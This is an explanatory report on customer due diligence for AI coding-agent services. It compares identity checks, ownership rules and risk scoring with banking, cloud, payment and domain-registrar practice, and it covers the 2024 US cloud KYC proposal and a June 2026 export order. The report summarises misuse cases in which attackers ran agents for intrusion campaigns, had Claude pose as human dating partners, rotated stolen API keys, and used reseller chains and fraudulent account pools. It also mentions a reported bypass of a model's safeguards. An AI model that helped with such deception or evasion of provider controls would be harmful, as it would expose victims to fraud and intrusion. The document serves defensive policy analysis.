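# Customer due diligence for AI coding agents, drawing on cloud, payment and domain-name practice

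## Coding agents, their abusive customers and the idea of due diligence

In an agentic coding service, an AI model writes code, runs commands and uses other software over many steps with little supervision. Companies sell these services online to customers they mostly never meet, and some of those customers use them to break into computer systems, commit fraud and spy. Customer due diligence means finding out who a customer is and what they want the service for, then checking for as long as the account is open that their use matches that purpose. The idea comes from banking. Cloud providers, payment processors and domain-name sellers also do versions of it for their own reasons, and have done so for longer than AI companies.

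### Why judge the customer at all

A person has to take the text a chatbot produces and use it on a computer, whereas a coding agent can do this itself. *How Claude Code works*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a loop in which the model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, gathers context, takes an action and verifies the result. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, changes the code and runs the test again until it passes, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*. An intruder can use the same loop to try a stolen password, read the server's reply and then try something else.

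Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes groups of agents that spent hours or days scouting, breaking into and stealing from several victims in parallel. One Chinese-speaking espionage group had its agents save target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could continue the campaign from where the last one stopped. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. However, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that 80% of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity had misused Claude Code.

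One defence is to judge each request as it arrives, usually with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block it. This works when a request is plainly harmful, but many steps of an attack are not. For example, a request for help finding the weak points of a login page is dual-use, because both security testers and attackers make it. Sometimes the same person is both. One extortionist in Anthropic's cases broke into several companies and claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, from two of them.

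A fraud case shows more clearly what judging requests alone can miss. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people during two weeks of April 2026. The instructions to the model resembled those of any role-play product. Anthropic concluded that the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the studio's claim that the service was fully human appeared in its advertising, outside the conversation. Someone who asked what the product was and then checked its marketing could have found the claim. But the studio bought access through resellers and throwaway organisations, so there was no identifiable customer to ask. Judging customers might catch abuse that judging requests misses, provided the provider can identify them.

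### What banks have to do

Know your customer (KYC) commonly refers to identity checks and due diligence together. A customer identification programme is the narrower duty to collect and verify identity details, mainly when an account opens. People often use the terms interchangeably. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, distinguishes them by their history. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks monitor client behaviour for money laundering, and the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, defined the identification programme. A company with an excellent identification programme may still not know what customers do after they sign up.

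FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for combating money laundering, divides the banking duty into four parts in FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016):

- identify the customer and verify that identity;
- identify and verify the beneficial owners, meaning the people behind a company;
- understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, so as to build a risk profile;
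- monitor over time, report suspicious transactions and, where the risk warrants it, update the customer's file.

Only the second part was new in 2016. Banks already had to identify their customers, and FinCEN considered the last two parts implicit in older rules.

For the second part, a company's beneficial owners are all the people who own 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it, so every company has between one and five. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) gives an example in which Allan holds 30% of a customer through Company A, while Betty holds 20% through Company A and 16⅔% through Company B, for a total of 36⅔%. Allan and Betty are both beneficial owners, but Carl and Diane, who hold 16⅔% each, are not.

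For each owner, the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identity number, and it must verify the person's identity, for which a photocopy of a passport can be enough. It does not have to investigate the company's ownership structure. FinCEN lets it rely on what the company's representative says about who the owners are, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, it no longer has to repeat these checks every time the same company opens another account. Even the strictest of these models therefore relies partly on what customers declare about themselves, and uses monitoring to catch false declarations.

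These rules bind banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and brokers in securities and commodities. They don't cover AI companies, but the four parts carry over fairly well. Ownership matters because companies hide behind other companies. Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent, though the shell company might have lied if asked who owned it. Purpose matters because some requests are dual-use. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a genuine security firm looking for holes in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them, and an unknown entity in North Korea asking for the same help.

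A coding service is arguably better placed than a bank to monitor what its customers do. A bank sees the size and destination of a payment and has to guess at the rest, while a coding service processes the work itself. However, the coding service is weaker at knowing who the customer is.

### Three older industries

Cloud providers rent out servers, storage and networks, a service known as infrastructure as a service. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the market at roughly $180 billion, with about two thirds of it held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Intruders rent servers to disguise where an attack comes from. Traffic from abroad then appears to start inside the United States, and the renter abandons the account before anyone can investigate it. Resellers make the renter even harder to identify. Providers act partly because abuse and payment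 fraud lose them money and damage their reputation, and partly because the law may come to require it, since the US government proposed an identity rule for them in 2024. However, Kelly and Saade observe that due diligence conflicts with easy sign-up, and that monitoring conflicts with the privacy customers demand.

Payment processors handle card payments for merchants, so their abusive customers are merchants, such as a shop that takes orders and ships nothing or a front company that charges stolen cards. Processors have an immediate financial reason to vet them. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card system reverses it and the processor has to recover the money from the merchant. If the merchant has emptied its account and disappeared, the processor bears the loss. Under their contracts, card networks also penalize processors whose merchants attract too many disputes, and in many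 countries processors are subject to anti-money-laundering law.

Registrars sell domain names to the public, and registries run whole endings such as .com or .dk. Abusive customers buy names for phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords), malware and scams, and abandon them after brief use. The pressure on registrars to act against abuse comes mostly from their contracts with ICANN, which oversees generic endings such as .com, accredits registrars and sets the terms on which they must respond to complaints. The scale of abuse suggests that this pressure is weak. The consultancy Interisle (2026) counted 85 million generic domain names created in 2025 and found 8.5 million of them, one in ten, on security companies' blocklists by May 2026. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names, and at one registrar 88% of new registrations ended up on a blocklist. Interisle's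 explanation is that registrars earn money on each sale and deterrence costs them money, while the victims bear the damage.

A coding service's incentive to vet customers falls between the processor's and the registrar's. The service loses money when somebody pays with a stolen card, because each task uses expensive computing. But when a customer uses the agent to break into a hospital, the hospital bears most of the loss, so the service's incentive to prevent that abuse looks more like the registrar's.

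### Four kinds of abusive access

The simplest kind is the account opened to do harm. Anthropic attributes its largest example to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models without permission. One pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through household internet lines. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one.

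A compromised account is a legitimate customer's account that an intruder is using. Often the intruder has only the customer's API key, the secret string with which a program identifies itself to the service. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended with that of the keys' owners. Intruders can also use stolen login sessions. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes malware that copied these sessions from users' computers, which let the thief into accounts that were already signed in.

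When a business resells access, the provider never deals with the end user. Anthropic traced one suspicious account to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A risk profile of the account would have averaged over all these customers, so it would not have accurately described any of them.

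The last kind, the real customer who turns to misuse, is the hardest to illustrate. The nearest match among Anthropic's cases is LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency to which investigators traced about 70 fake news sites and at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency was a working business and would presumably have passed an identity check. Anthropic does not describe an earlier period of honest use on the account, so it is unclear whether the agency turned to misuse or misused the service from the start.

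In practice the kinds overlap. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba operation also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and brokers sell stolen keys to resellers. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because the right response to one can be wrong for another.

*Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations*, which Graeme Bunton wrote as director of the DNS Abuse Institute, separates two cases that look identical in a complaint. In the first, somebody registered the domain to cause harm. In the second, somebody registered it for an honest purpose and an intruder later broke into the website. For a malicious registration, Bunton recommends that the registrar suspend the name, tell the registrant how to dispute the suspension, notify the web host and look through the registrant's other domains. For a hacked site, he recommends that the registrar warn the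 owner, offer help with the repair if it can, and notify the host. It should suspend the name only if the harm is substantial or the owner can't be reached, and even then only after a reasonable period, typically 72 hours.

The reason is that a registrar can only stop the domain name from working, which also takes down the owner's email and everything else that depends on the name. Afnic, the registry for .fr, also says that the host or the owner should remove the harmful content from a hacked site and that the name should stay up.

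It takes evidence to tell a maliciously registered domain from a hacked one. Malicious names tend to be new and to contain a brand name or a word like "login", whereas a hacked site usually has real content and a history. *Applying the COMAR classifier to 35k unique phishing URLs*, from SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch registry, found that 84% of the maliciously registered domains were less than a year old, while about 57% of the hacked ones had been registered at least six years before they were blacklisted. Age is therefore a useful signal (an observed fact that raises or lowers the estimated chance of abuse), though some criminals wait months before using a domain.

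The split between malicious and hacked domains depends heavily on which domains one counts. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) classifies about three quarters of recent phishing domains as malicious registrations and treats every domain not shown to be malicious as hacked. Interisle puts the malicious share at about 98% among blocklisted domains created in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from age, since a name registered last year has had little time to get hacked. Neither figure is a basis for estimating the split among coding accounts.

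The distinction still applies to coding accounts. Banning a hijacked account punishes the victim, and the thief moves on to the next key. An AI company can also respond more precisely than a registrar. Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, reports that after the session thefts Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods, refunded unauthorised charges and notified them by email. This response is close to Bunton's advice for a hacked website.

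The analogy does not hold for the other two kinds. If an old account suddenly starts scanning strangers' networks, it may have been stolen or its owner may have changed course, and the provider cannot tell which from the account's age. Banning a reseller cuts off all its customers, including the harmless ones, while the abusive customer can still buy elsewhere.

### Three stages in the life of an account

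Based on what several cloud providers told a working group, Kelly and Saade describe the providers' work in three successive phases: onboarding, detecting and responding. Microsoft paid for part of the project and most of the group's members came from the industry, so the account reflects what providers themselves consider good practice. No outsider measured the results.

Onboarding covers the sign-up of a new customer. The provider checks the customer's internet address, location, email domain, company details and payment information for inconsistencies. Most customers do not notice these checks. If the signals look bad, the provider adds steps, such as asking the customer to switch off a VPN, which hides their true location, or to hold an identity document up to the camera. In rare cases, it hires an outside firm to verify the customer's identity in full.

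Detection starts once the account is in use. Software looks for unusual behaviour and checks some accounts more closely, namely new ones, those that become active again after a long gap and those that resemble accounts the provider has already caught in abuse. The provider also uses reports from trusted outsiders.

The response stage begins with an alert and ends with a decision to examine the customer more closely, limit the account, suspend it or terminate it. The evidence is then used in the first two stages, because a confirmed case provides a profile that helps to spot the next one. A false positive (a legitimate customer wrongly flagged) can also improve detection if somebody notices the mistake.

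Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps the company's investigators follow: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. These steps fit into the second and third stages. Onboarding is not on the list, as expected, because the team studies misuse already under way. Onboarding is also the stage that helps least against stolen keys, because the thief never signs up.

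Providers can also check identity after sign-up. When Anthropic detects signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require an existing user to verify their identity, and an account that fails the check loses access.

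## Checking who the customer is

Anthropic can require a suspicious account to pass an identity check, which takes a few minutes and combines several tests. *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic's help page for users, describes the version run by Persona Identities, an outside verification firm. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Checks on companies also include questions about ownership, and many providers compare names with sanctions lists, but each of these steps proves less than people tend to assume.

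### What each step proves

The first step is to check an identity document. Anthropic accepts only original, physical, government-issued photo ID, and refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots and digital driving licences. This is stricter than the American banking rule, under which a bank can accept a photocopy, presumably because thousands of people can share a copied image, while a physical card can only be in one place at a time. If the document passes, the provider knows that somebody holds a genuine-looking document, but that person may not be the one named on it, because people steal, borrow and sell genuine documents.

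The selfie addresses this weakness. A live picture is evidence that a person is in front of the camera, and software then compares the face with the photo on the document and produces a similarity score. Whoever runs the check must choose the score that counts as a match. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, such as people whose passport photo is nine years old. A match means that the person at the camera is probably the person on the document, but it is weaker evidence than it used to be. Kelly and Saade warn that AI-generated documents, faces and live video increasingly deceive trained security staff as well as ordinary users.

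The check does not tie the verified person to whoever later gives the agent instructions. A straw buyer can pass it honestly and then sell the account, or pass it on behalf of a stranger for a fee.

Sanctions screening compares the customer's name and date of birth with government lists of people and companies that it is forbidden to do business with. A person usually has to review a match, because many people share a name and a Russian or Arabic name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. A clean result shows only that the name is not on the lists. Most hackers will pass, because a government has to identify a hacker before it can list them.

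When the customer is a company, the provider also wants to know who owns or controls it. If the provider uses the banks' threshold of 25% ownership, it would check only the manager of a company with five partners who hold 20% each. A shell company can pass every step if its sole owner on paper is a respectable nominee.

A successful check therefore shows that a real person who is not on any list was probably present when somebody verified the account. The provider wants to know what the account will do next, but identity is weak evidence of intent. The French agency that ran fake news sites, for example, was a genuine business.

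The check still makes it expensive to open accounts by the thousand, because each one needs another face and another document. A banned customer can't return simply by inventing a name. If the police investigate, the provider can identify a real person, though that person may be a straw buyer. How useful the check is depends on which customers the provider checks, and the US government has been trying to settle that question for cloud providers since 2021.

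### The American cloud proposal

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, published the proposal three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

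The government argues that foreign hackers change rented servers quickly and that resellers hide the hackers well. If a hacker rents through a foreign reseller that keeps no customer records, investigators can serve a legal demand for the hacker's name and get nothing useful. The proposal was therefore meant both to help investigators after an attack and to discourage attackers beforehand, and these aims should be tested separately.

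The department first asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. They indicated that providers normally required an email address and a payment method but differed in what else they collected.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed text. Each provider would write a customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, even for a free trial, it would collect:

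- the customer's full legal name or, for a company, every name it trades under and the country whose law governs it;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches or manages the account, with the date and time of each visit.

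The provider would collect the same details for a company's foreign beneficial owners, meaning individuals who hold at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. It would then verify identity through documents, other methods or both. The text does not prescribe particular documents. The provider's programme would have to set out when to refuse, restrict, close or more closely monitor an account if the provider could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

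The rule defines "foreign" unusually, because it treats anyone located in the United States as American, along with citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law. A Brazilian student in Boston would therefore count as American. If a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rule would not apply, but the provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check any claim to be American.

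Foreign resellers would need their own identification programmes. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Every provider would also have to report each year how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and what it planned to do about them.

A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements by running what the proposal calls an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would list red flags, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual activity on an account or a warning from a victim, then look for them, respond to them and keep the list current. Senior management would have to approve the programme. In deciding whether to grant the exemption, the Secretary of Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it had joined a consortium of providers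 that pooled data on abuse without exposing customers' private information. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

In effect, the proposal lets a provider choose between knowing who its customers are and watching what they do. The second option should suit a coding service, which sees its customers' work. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a coding service. It would apply to products that supply computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. An agent that works on the customer's own computer probably would not be covered, but one that runs the customer's code on the service's machines might be.

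The second part of the proposal, which came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110), would require providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023), published that same month, proposed a related scheme. It would apply KYC only above a threshold of computing power, to cover the developers of the most advanced models and leave smaller customers alone. A threshold makes sense for the danger from advanced models, but it would miss nearly all abuse of coding agents, since breaking into a company with a rented agent takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the model behind it.

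The proposal has not become law. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in force. AGORA still lists the rule as proposed, and *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the rule's entry on the federal rule-tracking site FR Tracker, shows no final version.

Meanwhile the department has restricted cloud customers in a different way, through export licences for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a rule in force since November 19, 2026. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau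 or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The department had previously held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

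Data-centre operators will have to learn where their biggest customers' parent companies are based, but someone who rents a single server or a coding agent is far below the threshold for this requirement. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 to 22 in January 2026, could reach further, but it was still before the Senate in March. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to any controlled item, though the details would depend on later regulations.

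### Cost, straw buyers and spies

Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the 2024 proposal's identification requirement an important step despite its limitations. They wanted the department to delay the part about AI training until allied countries had adopted matching rules. Most cloud providers objected to the whole proposal, especially its cost.

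The department estimated that compliance would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mostly because the department did not know how many firms the rule would cover. It estimated 25 if only the core providers counted and 1,837 if all the industries that resell cloud services did.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, web hosts, registries and registrars, called even the upper figure far too low. It pointed out that the department had assumed each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while a 2022 survey of banks found that a KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

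Neither number fits a typical cloud customer. Bank reviews can involve tracing a corporate client's owners and funds across several countries, while Anthropic tells users that its own check typically takes under five minutes. The $39 figure may even be too high for an individual with a passport and a phone, but it is almost certainly too low for a company with a chain of foreign owners.

The department's estimate of the number of checks looks more doubtful than its price per check. In the high estimate, carrying out the checks costs $71.5 million a year across 1,837 firms. At $39 each, that is about 1,000 checks per firm per year, and the low estimate works out at about 100. A large cloud provider surely signs up far more foreign customers than that. In the high estimate, updating the written programmes costs slightly more than checking customers. At the banks' lowest price, the 1.8 million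 checks in the high estimate would alone cost over $900 million.

The coalition's better argument is that a rule about foreign customers becomes in practice a rule about everyone, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has checked them all. The department more or less concedes this in the proposed text, which would require reasonable diligence on people who say they are American. The objection seems right, so the department should have counted American sign-ups too.

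The second objection is that attackers could use straw buyers. In comments to the department that Kelly and Saade reprint, the Institute for Security and Technology predicted that attackers would recruit Americans to open accounts for them, or invent an American and sign up from an American internet address. The exemption for Americans makes this much easier, because an attacker would only have to persuade the provider that no document check was due. The objection is strong against the proposal as drafted but weaker against identity checks in general. If a provider checked everybody, the attacker would need real people with real documents, who cost money and can talk to the police.

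The institute also expected that the rule would do no more than inconvenience sophisticated state hackers. That is hard to dispute, since a government can give its spies genuine passports in false names. But the argument does not apply to people with fewer resources than an intelligence service, who are responsible for plenty of abuse.

A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded more broadly in 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse and could cause friction with allies. The committee draws its members from industry, and it relied on judgement rather than measurement. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which quotes the committee at length, complains that the government has no evidence that identification programmes work. The complaint is fair, because the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it lacked the data to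 value the benefits and could not say with certainty how many attacks had used rented servers. However, the providers had no measurements either.

The argument that identity checks help investigations is stronger than the argument that they deter attackers. Kelly and Saade accept that the records would help to close a common gap in police work, though they care more about keeping attackers off American servers. A name on file can be useful even if it belongs to a straw buyer, as long as the buyer is a real person the authorities can reach.

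The institute recommended reversing the proposal to make the deterrence programme the default. Providers would get time to set one up, a published minimum standard and a chance to correct faults before losing approval. They would prefer this because it resembles what the larger providers already do. It also suits the risk better, because a check at sign-up does not catch somebody who hijacks an account a year later. But the case for it relies on the experience of the firms that would have to comply. Abuse figures from somewhere that introduced identity checks, covering the periods before and after, would be better evidence.

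### Registries that check their customers

Denmark's domain registry, then called DK Hostmaster and now Punktum dk, tightened its identity checks in 2017. It compares Danish registrants' details with the national registers of people and companies, sorts foreign applicants by risk and asks those it has doubts about for documents. According to the registry, the share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeit goods then fell from several per cent to well under one per cent.

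A drop of that size is hard to dismiss, but it comes from a before-and-after count with no comparison group, made by the organisation that ran the checks. European police forces were also seizing counterfeiters' domain names in those years, which may explain part of the drop. A counterfeiter who gives up a .dk name can also reopen under .com, which would leave shoppers hardly better off even though the Danish registry is cleaner.

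The result may also depend on the type of abuse. The owner of a counterfeit shop wants it to look Danish, rank in search results and stay online for months, so a check that delays the shop or exposes the owner does real damage. A phishing page can succeed within hours. Somebody who wants a coding agent for one break-in is more like the phisher, and would lose little if the provider discovered a week later that their identity document was false. Denmark also has a population register and an online login that nearly every adult uses. An American company selling coding agents worldwide has nothing comparable and has to rely on photographs of passports.

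The European Union has since extended a milder duty to all its members. Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and telephone number. They must publish their procedures for verifying this data and answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. Under the directive's preamble, they should also verify at least one way of contacting the registrant.

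Clicking a link in an email can satisfy that last requirement. The click shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but a criminal with a disposable address can click a link too. Article 28 therefore need not lead to identity checks like Denmark's, although a country or registry can go further. The article's effect on abuse will also be hard to measure, because many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law and then passed their laws at different times. The Danish numbers are still more informative for a service deciding whether to ask for documents, but they concern a different product and a different kind of crime.

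### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. Developers who want to use certain advanced models or features through its API, the interface through which programs use its models, have to show a government-issued identity document from a country OpenAI serves. The company presented this as a way to keep advanced models widely available while reducing misuse by a small minority of developers. Despite its name, the check mostly establishes that an identifiable individual is behind the account, and it does not show who owns the organisation.

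The most important detail is that a document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Under such a rule, the Alibaba-linked pool of nearly 5,000 accounts would have needed as many different documents within 90 days, assuming every account needed verification. The limit does little to stop someone who needs only one account, and OpenAI handles the riskiest security work separately through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

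Anthropic's checks, which began in April 2026, are more selective. Anthropic says users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Because it describes these triggers only in general terms, abusers have a harder time learning which behaviour to avoid, but honest customers can't prepare for the request either. That could matter to a business that depends on the agent for its daily work.

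A user whose check fails gets several more attempts, because checks often fail over a blurred photo or an expired document, and can then contact the company. Anthropic says it may still ban an account after verification if, among other reasons, the user has repeatedly broken its rules, opened the account from an unsupported country or is under 18. The document can show the user's age or suggest a link to an unsupported country, and some users have reported bans after showing Russian passports. Persona, rather than Anthropic, holds the images.

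Asking every customer for a document inconveniences all of them. Asking only suspicious customers inconveniences fewer people, but an abuser who doesn't trigger the company's warning signals is never checked. Figures on how many abusive accounts each company's checks have stopped, or how many honest customers gave up partway through, would help to settle which approach is better, but neither company seems to have published any.

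In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership rule for companies. It already refused to serve certain countries, including China, but subsidiaries registered elsewhere could still buy access. The new rule excludes any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates.

To apply this rule, the provider needs to know who the customer's shareholders are, who owns those shareholders, and how to count indirect ownership. An employee's passport and selfie don't show any of this. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of the customer. If the provider multiplies the shares, as FinCEN does in its example, the Chinese company holds 36% and the customer is under the limit. If the provider follows control up the chain instead, the Chinese company controls the Singapore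 firm, which controls the customer, so the customer is over the limit. Even a precise rule would depend on honest answers, which a shell company like MiniMax's has a strong incentive not to give.

### The order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its two most capable models at the time, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, issued under export-control powers, applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced the same day. Its other models stayed available.

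Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company complied but objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a widely used model.

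The restrictions lasted 18 days. The government lifted them on June 30, after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic therefore never had to build a version of the service that sorted customers by nationality.

A coding service would have had difficulty telling which of its customers were American citizens. It usually holds an email address, payment details and a record of internet addresses. These can suggest where a customer lives, but a German engineer in California also has an American card and an American internet connection. Even an identity check would not always have established citizenship. Anthropic's check accepts a driving licence, and foreigners who live in the United States hold American driving licences. A passport does show citizenship, but many Americans don't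 have one, so a service that admitted only holders of American passports would have shut out a large part of the public it was still allowed to serve.

The data that providers would have collected under the 2024 cloud proposal would not have solved this either. Under that proposal, the German engineer counts as American because she is in California, and the provider could have stopped asking once it had established that. Under the June order, however, she was a foreign national. Anthropic's ownership rule and the chip rule of November 2026 would also require the provider to know where her employer's parent company is based. A provider can therefore complete one of these checks correctly and still lack the information it needs to comply with another.

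A passport may not be enough to establish a customer's home country under ordinary export law. When a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, which Latham & Watkins explain is the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Somebody with two citizenships can show the passport from the earlier one, and a passport does not show whether its holder has since become a permanent resident elsewhere.

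The episode shows that whatever Anthropic knew about its customers' nationality was not reliable enough to act on that Friday evening. It does not prove that Anthropic knew nothing. The order arrived late and took effect at once, and a single mistake could have put the company in breach, so a cautious company might have switched everything off even with good records for most of its users. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition had warned that a provider must check all its customers to find the foreign ones. Because Anthropic had not done this, it had to cut off access for everyone.

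Business customers would have been the hardest to sort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's briefing, points out that people reach a model through their employer's internal tools, automated agents and other companies' products, as well as by logging in. In all these cases the provider sees one API key belonging to one company. The employer may know which of its engineers are foreign nationals, and the briefing advises companies to identify which of them could reach the two models. The provider would have to rely on what the employer says, much as a bank relies on what a company says about its owners.

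## Scoring new accounts from sign-up and payment data

A provider that asks only some customers for a passport has to choose them before they have used the service. At that point it has the customer's answers on the sign-up form, data from the browser and network connection, and the customer's chosen payment method. It uses these to estimate the chance that the account is abusive. A high estimate can lead to an extra check, a low spending limit or a refusal.

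### What a sign-up reveals

A website can recognise a device by its browser fingerprint, which combines details such as the installed fonts and the way the browser draws a hidden test image. Five accounts with the same fingerprint may belong to one person, according to *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe. They may also belong to five students using identical machines in a computer room.

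The network address gives a customer's rough location and often shows whether they are using a home line, a rented server or a VPN. The number of sign-ups per address can be more informative. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports over 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up with an AI video company that offered free trials. The attempts came from 251 addresses, an average of more than 400 each, and used disposable email domains.

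An email address at an established company's domain is mildly reassuring. Other company details help mainly when they conflict with other evidence, such as when a firm that claims twenty years of business has a domain registered last week. The provider learns little from consistent details, because anyone can copy them from a real company.

Stripe's *Free trial abuse* lists three payment warning signs: a prepaid card, a card from a different country than the network address, and a card that several new accounts use in quick succession. A prepaid card is a risk because the customer can leave it empty when the first real bill comes due. A trial that starts just after another one expires on the same device probably belongs to the same person.

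A new account's resemblance to accounts the provider has already caught is often the most direct evidence of abuse, but it can't identify an abuser the provider hasn't encountered before. Socure's *What Fake Accounts Are Really Costing AI Platforms* (2026) says that no single signal is conclusive, even though Socure sells identity checks and might be expected to claim more. The provider therefore has to combine several signals.

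### From signals to a probability

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of abusive accounts that show it, divided by the share of honest accounts that show it. If 20% of abusive accounts and 4% of honest ones use a disposable email address, the ratio is 5. The provider starts from the base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive, expresses it as odds, and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of signal 1 × ratio of signal 2 × ratio of signal 3

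In a hypothetical service, 1 account in 1,000 is abusive, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A new customer shows three signals with likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 10. Their product is 200, so the posterior odds are 200 to 999, and the probability of abuse is 200 ÷ 1,199, or about 17%. That is far higher than the initial 0.1%, but about five in six customers with this combination of signals are still honest.

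The absence of a warning sign also affects the score, though usually less than its presence does. In the email example, 80% of abusive accounts and 96% of honest ones have an ordinary address, which gives a ratio of 0.83. An abuser who gets an ordinary address therefore scores almost the same as everyone else.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Honest customers who show one signal must be just as likely to show another as honest customers who don't, and the same must hold among abusers. Sign-up signals are often not independent. For example, a customer who uses a VPN often appears to be in a different country from their card. If the VPN has the ratio of 5, the country mismatch has the ratio of 4, and the VPN fully explains the mismatch, then the mismatch adds no information. The product is then 50 instead of 200, and the probability is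 about 5% instead of 17%.

Multiplying the separate ratios for two signals can also understate the risk. Signing up from a university network is unremarkable, and so is naming a bank as the employer, but few honest customers do both.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reduces the first problem. It uses past accounts with known outcomes to fit the weights of all the signals together, so that overlapping signals share the weight. It still adds the signals up separately, so it misses informative combinations unless someone enters them as signals themselves. It also needs plenty of confirmed cases, which a new coding service won't have.

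### Cloud providers and payment processors

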